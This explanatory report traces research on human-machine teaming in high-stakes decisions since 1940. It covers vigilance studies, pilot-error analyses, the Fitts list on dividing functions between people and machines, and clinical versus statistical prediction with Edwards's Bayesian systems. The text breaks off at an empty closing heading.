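# Human-Machine Teaming in High-Stakes Decisions: Research Since 1940

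## The question and its wartime origins

Human-machine teaming is work in which people and machines depend on one another to reach a shared goal. Examples include a crew flying with an autopilot and a radiologist reading scans with a program that marks suspicious spots. The name is recent and has variants ("human-autonomy teaming", "human-AI teaming"), but the research is more than eighty years old. It began in the Second World War, when armed forces found that trained people were failing even when their equipment worked.

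In one such case, British aircraft used radar to hunt German submarines in the Bay of Biscay. On each long flight, an observer watched a radar scope for the small blip that meant a U-boat. The observers had extensive training and good reason to care. The radar displayed the blips, yet the observers missed more and more of them as the watch went on, according to the chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*. The submarines they missed were free to attack Allied shipping.

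The Royal Air Force could have shortened the watch, picked different observers, made the blip easier to see or built a device to sound an alarm. Each remedy implies answers to two questions that researchers have argued over ever since: how to divide the work between person and machine, and how the two should then work together. With an alarm, for instance, the machine does the searching, but the observer still has to decide whether to believe the alarm.

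In this report, an operator is the person who works with or oversees the machine, whether pilot, controller, clinician or commander. A function is a task that the operator and machine must accomplish between them, such as detecting a submarine or holding an altitude. Automation is a machine doing a function that a person did or could do. A high-stakes decision is one in which an error can cause death, serious harm or another loss that is hard to reverse. The radar observer's judgement about a faint blip was a high-stakes decision, even though it took a second and felt unimportant.

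### Equipment that outran its users

Before the war, engineers mostly designed machines for mechanical efficiency, and psychologists mostly selected and trained people to fit them. De Winter and Hancock (2021), in *Why human factors science is demonstrably necessary*, call this approach "Procrustean", after the host in Greek myth who stretched or cut his guests to fit a bed. It failed when machines changed faster than selection and training could keep up. Anti-aircraft gunners, for example, could not track the new fast aircraft.

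The psychologist Paul Fitts ran the Psychology Branch at Wright Field, the US Army Air Forces' engineering centre in Ohio. In *Psychological Research on Equipment Design*, Fitts (1947) wrote that the rush to produce new weapons and the huge numbers of men who had to learn to use them made it inevitable that some combinations of man and machine would not function. His branch opened only in July 1945. Roscoe (1997), in *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology*, recounts that the Applied Psychology Unit at Cambridge, under Frederic Bartlett, had started work on aircraft and tank equipment in 1939. None of these people had trained for the work, because the subject did not yet exist.

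Fitts wrote that minor design changes frequently improved an operator's efficiency much more than months of intensive training or careful screening for aptitude. If he was right, the armed forces had been putting too much effort into training and selection and too little into design.

### Mackworth's clock

Norman Mackworth, at Cambridge, was assigned the radar problem in 1943. He studied the observers' working conditions and then built a laboratory task that kept the monotony and little else (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). A six-inch pointer moved round a plain white surface in equal steps, one per second. Now and then it skipped a step, and the participant had to report the skip (Shalev, *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*). Shalev puts the rate at 12 skips in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* puts it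 at about 12 in each half-hour. At those rates, participants watched about 100 to 150 steps for each skip.

Some participants watched for one hour and some for two. Others did two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them. Mackworth also ran two variations on the two-hour watch. In one, participants waited for telephone instructions while they watched, and after an hour they received a single message encouraging them to try harder. In the other, a second display showed an aircraft supposedly entering a danger zone after an hour, and participants knew to expect more signals there.

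*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that detection fell by about 10 percent after the first 30 minutes, then declined more slowly for the rest of the two hours. A half-hour break fully restored performance. Waiting for a telephone message made people perform worse overall, but receiving it sharply improved their performance. The danger zone had no effect on performance.

The ten percent loss came early, and later work found the same pattern with many other tasks. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of this research, reproduces curves from three laboratories. Detections fall from about 85 percent to 75 in one, and from around 70 percent to a little over 50 in the other two. There are exceptions. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that Jack Adams and his colleagues found little or no decline over several hours when people watched complex displays with between 6 and 36 sources,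 although these observers missed a fair number of signals throughout.

It is harder to say exactly what declines. Observers who had been missing the skips caught them again straight after a telephone message, so they could still see them, which counts against tired eyes as a simple explanation. From 1963 researchers used signal detection theory to separate sensitivity, which is how well an observer can tell a signal from a non-signal, from the criterion, which is how sure the observer must be before reporting one. A count of hits combines the two. Broadbent and Gregory found that observers grew more cautious over the watch, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found in the same year that sensitivity fell. *The vigilance decrement* traces the disagreement to the present and adds a third possibility, that observers simply stop attending for stretches of the watch. The difference matters to designers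 because feedback might correct excess caution but would do less for a loss of sensitivity. Norman Mackworth's results do not fit the caution account neatly. If observers were merely cautious, a briefing to expect more signals should have made them readier to report them, but his briefing had no effect.

Mackworth assumed that, for his purposes, he could reduce hunting submarines to one repeated act of noticing and treat the observer as a detector whose efficiency drifts with time. This simplification let him measure the drift, but it left out the noise of the aircraft, the rest of the crew and any consequence of a miss.

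### Pilot error as design error

Like Mackworth's watchers, pilots made mistakes, but they had too much to do rather than too little. Accident reports attributed their mistakes to "pilot error". Roscoe recounts that in 1943 Alphonse Chapanis, then the only psychologist at Wright Field, had to find out why the crews of certain aircraft kept retracting the wheels instead of the flaps after landing. Chapanis saw that the two controls in those aircraft were side by side and looked nearly identical. In the C-47 transport, the controls were apart and worked differently, and copilots never made the mistake. The mistakes stopped once the two controls felt different in the hand, with a miniature rubber-tyred wheel on the tip of the one for the wheels and a wedge on the tip of the one for the flaps.

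Fitts and his colleague Richard Jones did this systematically, collecting 460 accounts of errors in using controls through interviews and written reports, according to The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (2022). Half of the reported errors were substitutions, in which the pilot operated the wrong control, according to *Show Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes*, a newspaper account of what appears to be the same study.

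Their companion report covers 270 errors in reading instruments and understanding signals. For Aero Medical Laboratory's *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), the interviewers saw fifty pilots one at a time, with a wire recorder running, and fifty more in groups of five to ten. They also sent out printed forms. Each pilot described in detail one error that he had made or had watched someone else make. The reports were anonymous, and the researchers accepted only first-hand accounts. They then sorted the errors by the kind of psychological difficulty involved:

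| Kind of error | Share of the 270 |
|---|---|
| Misreading an instrument with several pointers, or a pointer and a numbered window | 18% |
| Reading an indication backwards, so that the correction makes things worse | 17% |
| Misunderstanding hand signals, warning lights or radio signals | 14% |
| Being unable to see the markings properly | 14% |
| Mistaking one instrument for another | 13% |
| Trusting an instrument that was not working | 9% |
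| Misreading the scale | 6% |
| Believing a bodily illusion over the instrument | 5% |
| Forgetting to check an instrument | 4% |

Thirty-six pilots described misreading the altimeter by exactly 1,000 feet, an error that made up 13 percent of the whole collection. The standard altimeter covered about 40,000 feet in steps of 20, using three pointers on one small dial, and the pilot had to combine their readings. If he misread the thousands pointer, the large hundreds pointer still looked right, and he usually believed that he was higher than he was. One pilot said that "pilots are pushing up plenty of daisies today" because of this error on dark nights.

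Experienced pilots also misread instruments. First pilots made 125 of the 270 errors, and cadets made 48. Fitts and Jones concluded that proper design should eliminate most instrument-reading errors, but only after much more research on what people need from a display.

Fitts and Jones were probably right that many so-called pilot errors are really due to the design of the instruments, but they started from that assumption, and their 270 accounts do not prove it. The figures are shares of the errors that pilots remembered and chose to report, with no count of how often pilots read the same dials correctly. Only 187 of the 524 returned forms contained a usable instrument error, a lower proportion than for the question about controls, and Fitts and Jones allowed that instrument errors might go unnoticed or be harder to recall. The survey also could not include pilots who died after misreading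 an altimeter. Chapanis's case is better evidence of cause because it has a comparison aircraft and a fix that worked, although Roscoe's account of it is a recollection and gives no accident counts.

*Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) applied the classification to people driving cars and using computers, and found that the categories for control errors carried over better than those for instruments.

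Fitts and Jones assumed that pilots were competent and that their mistakes followed patterns a designer could foresee. They therefore held that the machine should be changed. They did not ask whether a machine should read the altimeter in the pilot's place.

### Craik's operator in the loop

Kenneth Craik, another member of Bartlett's Cambridge group, described the operator in engineering terms. He studied tank gunnery during the war and died in 1945. His two papers on the theory of the human operator in control systems appeared in 1947 and 1948.

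A gunner following a moving target sees a gap between the sight and the target and turns a handle to close it. The gun moves, the gap changes, and he responds to the new gap. This is a control loop, like the one a thermostat uses to hold a temperature. Craik divided the human part into a chain: senses that register the gap, a computing stage that works out a response, muscles that amplify it, and limbs that deliver it to the handle. Each link has measurable properties.

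Craik found that the operator corrects in separate pushes about half a second apart, even when the movement looks smooth, and does not adjust a push once it is under way. In half a second an aircraft flying at 300 miles an hour covers 220 feet. A gunner who only reacts will therefore always be behind, so he has to predict where the aircraft will be, and the designer can help by changing the rest of the control loop. In *Psychological Aspects of Equipment Design*, Fitts (1949) organised his treatment of controls around the operator as a link in a control system, and went through the lags, gear ratios and friction that a designer might alter to suit him.

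Treating the operator as a component also made it possible to work out where improvement would pay. Fitts, drawing on Chapanis, gave the rule for combining the errors of a system's parts. If the errors are unrelated, their squares add:

σ²(total) = σ²(person) + σ²(machine)

Suppose the machine contributes an error of 10 and the person an error of 50. The total error is the square root of 10² + 50², or about 51. A perfect machine would reduce it only to 50, a gain of 2 percent, so further work on the machine is hardly worth the effort. Halving the person's error to 25 would reduce the total to about 27.

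The sum is valid only if the errors are uncorrelated. Otherwise the formula needs further terms, and the errors may well be correlated if the operator acts on what the machine displays. Craik's account suits tracking, where the operator can see the error to be corrected. But a commander deciding whether a blip is a submarine or a fishing boat cannot see an error on the screen, and may learn of a mistake only when it is too late to correct it.

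### The views that followed

Once researchers had put person and machine in the same equation, an obvious next step was to give each function to whichever did it better, and a 1951 report edited by Fitts proposed a way to decide. Critics doubt that anyone can compare the two function by function, since handing over one function changes the rest of the operator's job. Other researchers argued that where a formula has a better record than the expert, it should combine the evidence or replace the expert outright. Engineers who wanted to keep people in charge made them supervisors who set how much the machine does. A supervisor must be able to watch for hours and then take over, and Mackworth's clock experiments gave early reason to doubt that many people can. Later researchers argued that coordination matters more than the division of work, and some began to call the machine a teammate, which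 others consider a mistake. Designers also tried to manage operators' trust and to provide explanations that would help people judge a machine's advice, with results that are still in dispute. None of the three wartime studies tested whether person and machine together decide better than either does alone, which is what all these proposals are supposed to achieve.

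## The view that work should be divided by comparing abilities

Fitts and Jones had asked how to redesign the instruments that pilots misread. By 1951 Fitts was also asking which jobs a person should do at all. Deciding which of a system's functions go to the person and which to the machine is called function allocation. The simplest method is to compare the two on each function and choose whichever does it better. Most later discussions start from the comparison in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Frick and colleagues, 1951).

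### Eleven comparisons

Ten psychologists from six private and two government laboratories wrote the report, with Fitts as editor. The group, which included Chapanis, declined to say who had written which chapter. The Air Navigation Development Board, the US body planning new traffic control equipment, paid for the work because it wanted a research programme to run alongside its engineering. The group interviewed staff at control centres, surveyed sixty controllers and spent ten days in August 1950 planning and writing.

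They argued that anyone who decides to build a machine has usually already judged that it will outperform a person in quality, speed or reliability. Few rules existed for making that judgement, so they offered some general answers.

| Ahead in 1951 | Ability | The authors' reason or example |
|---|---|---|
| People | Noticing very faint light or sound | The eye can see a match flare 15 miles away on a dark night |
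| People | Recognising patterns in what they see or hear | A driver knows his own car when it is dusty, in any light and from any angle |
| People | Improvising and changing method | A machine tries only the kinds of solution its designer planned |
| People | Keeping a great deal in memory for years and recalling the relevant part | People fit new facts in with what they already know |
| People | Working out a general rule from particular cases | Scientists form new principles from masses of data |
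| People | Using judgement | An experienced controller can handle an emergency unlike any before it |
| Machines | Reacting fast and applying great force smoothly | A person needs more than a tenth of a second even to begin moving a control |
| Machines | Doing the same routine task again and again | Machines do not get bored |
| Machines | Holding information briefly and then wiping it | People find it hard to clear their minds for the next task |
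| Machines | Working out what follows from given rules, including arithmetic | A computer can check every deduction from a set of postulates |
| Machines | Doing many things at once | A person can attend properly to only one problem at a time |

The authors admitted that some of their statements were little better than informed opinion. Measurements supported their statements on speed. In one study, researchers blindfolded and disoriented pilots in flight, then let them see either the instruments or the ground. The pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to start levelling the aircraft when they saw the instruments and 1.35 seconds when they saw the ground. The authors called judgement "nebulous" and offered only a description of it and a hypothetical example involving a controller. They also limited every comparison to "present-day machines", because they could not foresee what engineers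 would build.

### The list applied to a queue of aircraft

Aircraft from many places reach the small airspace around a runway at irregular intervals, and the controller must turn them into an evenly spaced stream by changing their speed, height or length of path. In 1951 controllers mostly held aircraft in stacks and brought them down one layer at a time, and delays occasionally reached several hours. Careful timing of take-offs could not solve the problem. Pilots on the Berlin Airlift who took off three or four minutes apart could not keep that spacing along the air corridors to the city.

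Taken literally, the list would divide the controller's job like this:

1. Find each aircraft on the radar scope. This means noticing faint blips and recognising patterns, so the controller keeps it.
2. Remember each aircraft's height, speed and heading until it lands, then forget them. This is brief storage followed by erasure, so the machine gets it.
3. Calculate when each aircraft will reach the runway and the shortest safe path there. This is deduction, so it also goes to the machine.
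4. Put the aircraft in order. On an ordinary afternoon fixed rules are enough and the machine can apply them. If a pilot reports a failed engine, the order becomes a matter of judgement and goes back to the controller.
5. Send each pilot a heading, and check that no two aircraft have the same block of space. This is routine work on many aircraft at once, so the machine does it.

On a quiet day the controller would watch the scope while the machine did nearly everything else. In an emergency he would suddenly have to take charge of a sequence he had not arranged.

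The division also depends on how the designer first breaks up the task. Noticing one faint blip is a human strength and tracking forty aircraft at once is a machine strength, but "finding each aircraft" involves both, and the list has no rule for such cases. Landry's *System Modeling to Identify Agent Functions in Complex Human-Integrated Systems* breaks the job of preventing conflicts between aircraft into four functions: detecting the current state of the traffic, controlling it, detecting the minimum time available for that control, and controlling that minimum time. Landry considers these functions necessary and sufficient, and allows either a person or a machine to perform them. None of them matches a single line of the 1951 list.

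Which system performs better also depends on conditions. Fitts and colleagues recommended testing systems until they broke down, because the better system in light traffic might collapse in heavy traffic while the other still handled some of the load. They gave the example of automatic telephone exchanges, which had failed completely when overloaded during a disaster. Informed people believed that human switchboard operators would have got at least some calls through.

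### The warnings around the list

The authors saw much of this trouble coming. Before comparing abilities, they described four possible roles for people in future traffic control:

- People might have no part in running the system, only in building and maintaining it.
- They might monitor automatic equipment and take over if it failed.
- They might perform certain critical functions, such as planning and reasoning, while semi-automatic machinery did most of the work.
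- They might go on making most of the decisions, with better displays, computers and communications to help them.

The authors criticized monitoring at the greatest length. They cited Mackworth's experiments and wrote that people with little to do become inattentive and sometimes fall asleep. An alarm would get the monitor's attention, but he might still react badly, because to decide sensibly he would have to understand the traffic at the moment of the failure and just before it. He would therefore have to follow the traffic closely all along, in a job that makes it very hard to stay alert. Lisanne Bainbridge made this difficulty famous in 1983.

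Their remedy was to have machines monitor people. For example, equipment should prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same space. The railways already had a similar arrangement, in which people kept the traffic moving while mostly automatic devices guarded against collisions. The authors conceded that people did monitor electrical substations, and they asked for studies of power plants and military lookout posts to test their view. Their view was a reasonable extrapolation in 1951 from a few experiments.

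They were more confident that an operator's job should keep him active and interested. This advice conflicts with the list. Dividing work by ability alone would give the machine all the routine work, but the controller may need to keep some of it, even where the machine would do it better, to stay alert and in practice.

The same conflict arises over skill. They wrote that a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may lose some of his skill in flying by hand, and that one who routinely uses automatic landing equipment may lose his skill in landing. They proposed judging equipment partly by this effect. They had also found that assistants at most control centres learned little on the job, because the centres had arranged their new flight progress boards so that the assistant could not see what the controller was doing. The authors expected that the government might soon have to open special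 schools for controllers.

Only the eleven comparisons became famous, and they include none of this. Later writers called them "MABA-MABA", for "men are better at, machines are better at".

Critics have sometimes read a low opinion of people into the report. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) describes a field that has long considered it legitimate to see humans as fallible machines at best, and credits Fitts with the remark that "we have hardly attempted to improve the worker himself". Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that submitted the report, was quoting Dupin, the author of an early nineteenth-century mechanics textbook, when he included the remark in the foreword. In the next sentence, Dupin placed the worker above all other instruments because the worker observes and corrects himself.

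### Jordan's objection

By the early 1960s practitioners were complaining that ten years of work had produced no systematic method for allocating functions. Nehemiah Jordan argued in 1963 that the mistake was comparing people with machines. De Winter and Dodou (2011) point out in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* that he accepted the facts in all the existing versions of the Fitts list but objected to how designers would use them. Once designers describe a person in terms that suit a machine, they can always look for a machine that scores higher. To the extent that man is comparable to a machine, Jordan wrote, "we do not really need him any more". Designers then end up trying to remove the person from the system.

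Jordan held that people and machines are complementary. People are flexible but inconsistent, while machines are consistent but completely inflexible. A designer should therefore ask what each can supply that the other lacks. In the queue of aircraft, the computer's landing order is safe to use only because a controller can overrule it when an engine fails. The controller can overrule it sensibly only if he can see the order and how much time remains to change it. Giving step 3 to one and step 4 to the other leaves out this connection between the steps.

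He was right that the list leaves it out, but he still compared people with machines. De Winter and Dodou observe that his contrast between flexible people and consistent machines is itself a shortened Fitts list. A designer who wants each to make up for the other's weaknesses still has to find out what those weaknesses are. Later critics went further, arguing that handing a function to a machine also changes the person's strengths and weaknesses, so a machine cannot simply replace a person. They use the term "substitution myth" for the belief that it can.

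### The paradox of comparison

A related objection is that the method is self-defeating. The psychologist James Reason argued in 1987 that a machine should do any task designers can describe exactly, and that the rest require a person's ill-defined flexibility. Designers then have no need to compare abilities, and the human side of the comparison lists only what nobody has yet managed to describe.

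Fitts had reached the same conclusion in 1962. He argued that if psychologists understood how a person performs a function, they would have a mathematical model of it, and engineers could presumably use the model to build a machine that performed the function as well or better. In his view, engineers' inability to build such a machine simply showed "our ignorance of the answers to fundamental problems of psychology". He wrote that he had fallen into "the trap of trying to make a list", and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

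De Winter and Dodou call the paradox fallacious. They argue that the 1951 report credited people with precisely those abilities that nobody can describe mechanically, such as induction, and warned against relying only on a machine model of human behaviour. This reply is weak because it accepts the dilemma and puts people on one side of it. A better reply is that the paradox confuses describing good performance with describing how a person achieves it. To compare a controller with a computer, a designer must be able to say what counts as good control, such as few conflicts and short delays, but does not need to know how the controller achieves it. A designer can therefore measure a human skill against a machine's without being able to write the skill down as a program.

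### A theory of what gets automated

Robert Fuld made a more practical complaint in 1993, writing from his own design experience that formal function allocation was a frustrating way to design anything. In *The Future of Function Allocation*, Hancock and Scallen (1996) were not surprised by the criticism, but they were worried that nobody replied to it while major textbooks went on recommending the method. They argued that designers never know enough about a future situation to describe every task in the terms the list requires.

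Fuld later called function allocation a useful theory but not a practical method. De Winter and Dodou base their defence on its usefulness as a theory. They treat the list as a scientific theory meant to explain or predict which functions designers have automated, and judge it by six criteria from cognitive science: whether it is plausible, consistent with what is known, understandable, simple, accurate and general.

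De Winter and Dodou admit that the list omits much, including fatigue, motivation, maintenance costs, differences between individuals, and tasks that people and machines do equally well or equally badly. But they think a theory should leave things out. More detailed models tend to apply only to narrow cases. One calculates how long an in-car system should wait between messages to a driver, based on the driver's age, the speed and the curve of the road. De Winter and Dodou doubt that its calculations would hold outside the laboratory. In their view, theories of complementarity have the opposite fault, because they never give a definite answer about whether to automate a function.

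De Winter and Dodou support their claim that the list predicts well by pointing to aviation, robotics and driving, where machines usually gather the data and run the automatic controls while operators diagnose, plan and decide. This broadly fits the list, but it is a general observation, not a count of decisions that could have gone either way. The theory is also hard to refute because they include cost in their definition of performance, so a cheap machine that does a job badly can fit the theory as well as an expensive one that does it well. They also state its central regularity as a rule that if the machine surpasses the human, "the function must be automated". A theory that only describes past decisions cannot establish what must be done. A company may automate a job because the machine is cheaper and faster and still be making a mistake, for the reasons about alertness and skill that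 the 1951 authors gave.

### What happens when the human column empties

The rule of dividing work by comparing abilities can still hold even if the eleven entries on the 1951 Fitts list become outdated. De Winter and Hancock (2015), in *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, tested how the entries had held up by asking 249 engineering master's students whether people surpassed machines or machines surpassed people on each one. Another 2,948 people from 103 countries answered the same questions online. The respondents put machines ahead in detection, perception and long-term memory, all of which the 1951 list had assigned to people.

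The survey measured opinion, and its short statements can be read in different ways. For example, a respondent who thinks of infrared cameras will rate the machine as better at detection. Fitts and colleagues had already noted in 1951 that instruments could respond to energy that human eyes and ears cannot sense. De Winter and Hancock conclude that the original authors had anticipated some of the apparent disagreements.

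Machines have since improved more than opinion of their abilities had by 2015. In pattern perception, de Winter and Dodou could already cite computers that beat people at recognising faces and reading lips in some conditions. By 2025, widely used AI systems could identify objects in ordinary photographs despite changes in light and angle, the ability that the 1951 report had illustrated with the dusty car.

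The 1951 report's entry on induction no longer describes a general human advantage. The report stated that nobody had succeeded in building a machine capable of induction, and gave the original idea behind Einstein's theory as an example of it. Machine learning later enabled programs to infer general rules from examples, which is a form of induction. By 2026 AI systems could work out the rule of an unfamiliar puzzle from a handful of examples, and they had proved mathematical conjectures that people had failed to prove for decades. A finished proof is deduction, but finding one also takes good guesses about which ideas to try.

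Judgement is harder to score. In the 1951 report, it meant using similar past cases to deal with a new one. According to the report, a system needs people with judgement to the extent that its designers have not reduced its operations to "logical, pre-set procedures". This assumed that a machine could only follow procedures somebody had written. Modern AI systems learn from examples, and in 2026 they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, choosing many of the steps themselves. A job therefore no longer needs a person just because nobody has written a procedure for it, which also defeats Reason's dilemma. But success at software does not show how well a system would handle an engine failure in crowded airspace. An air traffic controller may get only one attempt, without a programmer's usual chance to run the code and try again. Such emergencies are also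 rare, so comparing error rates would take a long time.

If machines eventually outperform people on every item in the list, the rule will assign them every function and no longer divide the work. Engineers are already looking for a more useful approach. *Function allocation myths process and emerging methods* (2025), a review for designers of nuclear plant controls, still starts from the Fitts list but searches for techniques suited to current technology. *Function allocation in complex systems* proposes treating allocation as a central choice in the design of the whole system, which concerns the people who commission, pay for and use the system as well as the engineers.

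As in the old method, designers would still have to break the work into functions and measure how well people and machines perform them, including under overload and after a breakdown. But they could not assign the work by comparing scores alone. Suppose a machine misses 1 in 100 conflicts between aircraft and a controller misses 5 in 100. A designer who compared only these scores would choose the machine alone, with a miss rate of 1 percent. If the controller also checks the traffic, and his misses are unrelated to the machine's, both will miss the same conflict only 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 of the time, or once in 2,000. Adding the controller cuts misses by a factor of twenty, though perhaps with more false alarms. But if the controller misses exactly the conflicts that the machine misses, he adds nothing. To choose between these arrangements, the designer has to know how often the two fail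 together, which cannot be calculated from their separate scores.

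## The view that a formula should combine or replace human judgement

Function allocation divides a whole job between person and machine. A separate group of psychologists divided a single judgement, such as whether a prisoner will break parole, into gathering the facts and combining them into a prediction. An expert can combine the facts by thinking them over, which psychologists call clinical prediction. Statistical or mechanical prediction instead uses a fixed procedure, such as adding up points, that always produces the same prediction from the same facts, even if a clerk does it by hand.

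### Meehl's comparison

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, collected the existing comparisons of human and statistical prediction in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces these comparisons back to 1928, when the sociologist Burgess studied 3,000 parolees from Illinois prisons. Burgess took 21 facts about each parolee, such as age, crime and previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

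In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted the grades of new students. They had test scores, personality inventories, an eight-page form about each student's home and hobbies, and an interview. An equation that used only an aptitude score and high school grades predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

Meehl found about 20 such studies, and in every one the formula did at least as well as the experts. (He had scored one study for the experts, but its statistics turned out to be inflated.)

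A much larger body of evidence came later. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues of 136 studies of health and human behaviour, found that mechanical methods were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Grove and Meehl had already described its results, counting a difference as clear if it was at least as large as that between 50 and 60 percent correct. By that standard, the formula did clearly better in 64 studies, the experts did clearly better in 8, and the two were roughly level in the other 64. The experts' experience and training made little difference. In most of the studies, the experts had all the information the formula used and more.

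The eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common, and Grove and Meehl attributed them to chance and the experts' extra information. They also argued that a tie should count in the formula's favour, because a formula usually costs less. That is reasonable for college admissions but less clearly right for high-stakes decisions, because the meta-analysis compared accuracy and did not weigh the harm each error caused. A formula that is right slightly more often could still do more harm if more of its errors are fatal.

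### The broken leg

Meehl himself described the case that defenders of expert judgement have used ever since. In it, a formula gives a 90 percent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but a forecaster then learns that the professor has just broken his leg. The forecaster should ignore the formula. It does not account for broken legs and could hardly do so, since too few professors break their legs for anyone to estimate how much a broken leg should change the prediction.

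The broken-leg case is a good argument for letting an expert overrule a formula, but only if the expert can tell a decisive fact from an ordinary detail. Suppose a formula gets 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no predictions right, and ten of its errors involve a decisive fact that it leaves out. An expert who overrules it in just those ten cases raises the number of correct predictions to 810. But if the expert also sees something special in 90 ordinary cases, where the formula is right 80 percent of the time, overruling it there corrects 18 errors and creates 72 new ones, and the total falls to 756.

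The experts in the meta-analysis were free to use any decisive facts, or "broken legs", they noticed, and they seldom beat the formula. Either such facts were rare in those studies or the experts treated too many facts as decisive. But parole boards and admissions offices deal with large numbers of similar cases, whereas an air traffic controller may have to handle an aircraft with a failed engine. The decisive fact is then obvious, and ignoring it could kill people. The studies give little guidance on how often such cases arise.

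### Edwards's division of a judgement

Some of the facts that a formula combines may be human impressions. In a 1941 study of shock therapy for schizophrenia, a 30-item scale included psychiatrists' views of a patient's character. The scale correctly identified 90 percent of the patients who went into remission, compared with 52 percent for the psychiatric staff. The psychiatrists' impressions were evidently useful when the scale combined them.

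The psychologist Ward Edwards built a system on this principle in the 1960s. As Edwards (1966), in *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems*, explains, people judge each report as it arrives, and a computer combines their judgements. For each report a person estimates a likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the report would be if one hypothesis were true than if a rival were true. The computer then applies Bayes's rule, the theorem in probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

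new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a naval commander thinks there is a 10 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a submarine is in a bay. Three reports arrive, and an analyst judges each one separately.

| Report | Likelihood ratio | Odds of a submarine | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| A blip on a radar scope | 4 | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| A fisherman's sighting of a periscope | 3 | 12 to 9 | 57% |
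| Oil on the water | 2 | 24 to 9 | 73% |

No single report is strong evidence, but together they make it more likely than not that a submarine is present. The order in which the reports arrive does not change this probability.

Edwards wanted the computer to choose the action as well, by calculating which one had the best average result. This also requires a value for each outcome. If missing a submarine is 20 times as bad as searching for nothing, a search is worthwhile at any probability above about 5 percent, so the commander should have ordered one before the first report. A more accurate probability improves a decision only if it falls on the other side of such a threshold from the original estimate.

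In this scheme, people still had to list the possible actions and hypotheses and say how good or bad each outcome would be. An experienced commander could also veto an absurd conclusion, which allowed for "broken leg" cases, where a person knows a decisive fact that the formula leaves out. Edwards hoped that commanders would seldom, if ever, need to do so.

### Reports that share a source

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if each one takes account of the reports already counted. Suppose the fisherman had heard about the radar blip on the radio and was repeating it. The commander who multiplied by 3 would then have counted the blip twice. Given the blip, the fisherman's report is just as likely with or without a submarine, so its ratio should be 1 instead of 3, and the final odds become 8 to 9, a probability of 47 percent.

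Reports can go together without causing this problem. Edwards gave the example of Russia cancelling army leave and recalling its diplomats. The two events are likely to coincide because both are signs of a coming war, and each still counts in full as evidence. The problem arises when something other than the hypothesis links the reports. Such a link can also make a pair of reports stronger evidence than their separate ratios suggest. In a murder case, a left-handed suspect and a blow from the left mean much more together than either does alone.

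Edwards thought that designers could often ignore links between reports, especially with technical sensors. This seems optimistic, because radio interference can produce false blips on two radars at once. Where the links matter, someone has to judge each report in light of all the earlier ones, and the method loses much of its simplicity.

### How cautiously people revise

Experiments such as one with poker chips led Edwards to distrust people's ability to combine evidence. The experimenters drew chips from a bag that was either 60 percent blue and 40 percent red or the reverse. After each draw, participants estimated the probability that the bag was mostly blue. When the draws included 25 more blue chips than red, the correct answer was above 99.99 percent, but people typically said 80 to 90 percent. Paying participants for accuracy reduced the error but didn't eliminate it. Edwards called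 this pattern conservatism because people revised their estimates in the right direction but not far enough.

In *A Study in Probabilistic Information Processing (PIP)*, Kaplan and Newman (1963) gave an early version of the system to 18 students. The students saw where simulated nuclear bombs had landed and had to work out whether the enemy was aiming at military, industrial or civilian targets. Both the students' direct estimates and Bayes's rule favoured the correct target, but the rule reached higher probabilities, and did so sooner. But when the same laboratory made the bombing problem more complicated, the system did slightly worse than people's direct estimates.

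Edwards's main experiment used an imaginary world of 1975, with a fifty-page history that participants had to learn. Thirty-four students read reports from radar, spies and satellites and judged whether any of several wars was about to begin. The experimenters first tried to estimate the probability of each report under each hypothesis, but found it impossible. A report that a diplomatic cake had candied edelweiss on it was less probable than one that mentioned only candied flowers, although the type of flower had nothing to do with war. Likelihood ratios solved this problem because they compare a report's probability under two hypotheses, and an irrelevant detail affects both equally and cancels out.

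One group of students estimated likelihood ratios for the computer to multiply. The other groups combined the evidence themselves and gave their answers as odds, probabilities or fair prices for insurance against war. All the groups largely agreed on which way the evidence pointed. But where the computer's odds for a war reached 99 to 1, the students who gave odds put them at about 4 to 1, and the insurance prices implied odds of about 2 to 1.

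Edwards concluded that his system was at least twice as efficient as its nearest rival. He based this on how far the evidence moved each group, but the world in the experiment was invented, so nobody could say how far it should have moved them. He acknowledged this and reported a smaller experiment in which the correct odds could be calculated. In that experiment, the computer's odds were far better than people's own, though sometimes too extreme and sometimes not extreme enough.

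The poker-chip experiments support the system when the structure of the evidence is known, but the case is weaker for real evidence. In a 1965 study that Edwards cites, nurses gave ratios for how strongly each sign after an operation pointed to one condition over another, and also estimated the overall probabilities. Multiplying their ratios produced much higher odds than their overall estimates implied. Edwards took this as a failure to combine the evidence. But signs of illness often have a common cause, so the multiplication may have counted some of them twice. This cannot happen with poker chips drawn at random, so some of what looks like excessive caution in the laboratory may be sensible elsewhere.

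### Licklider's partnership

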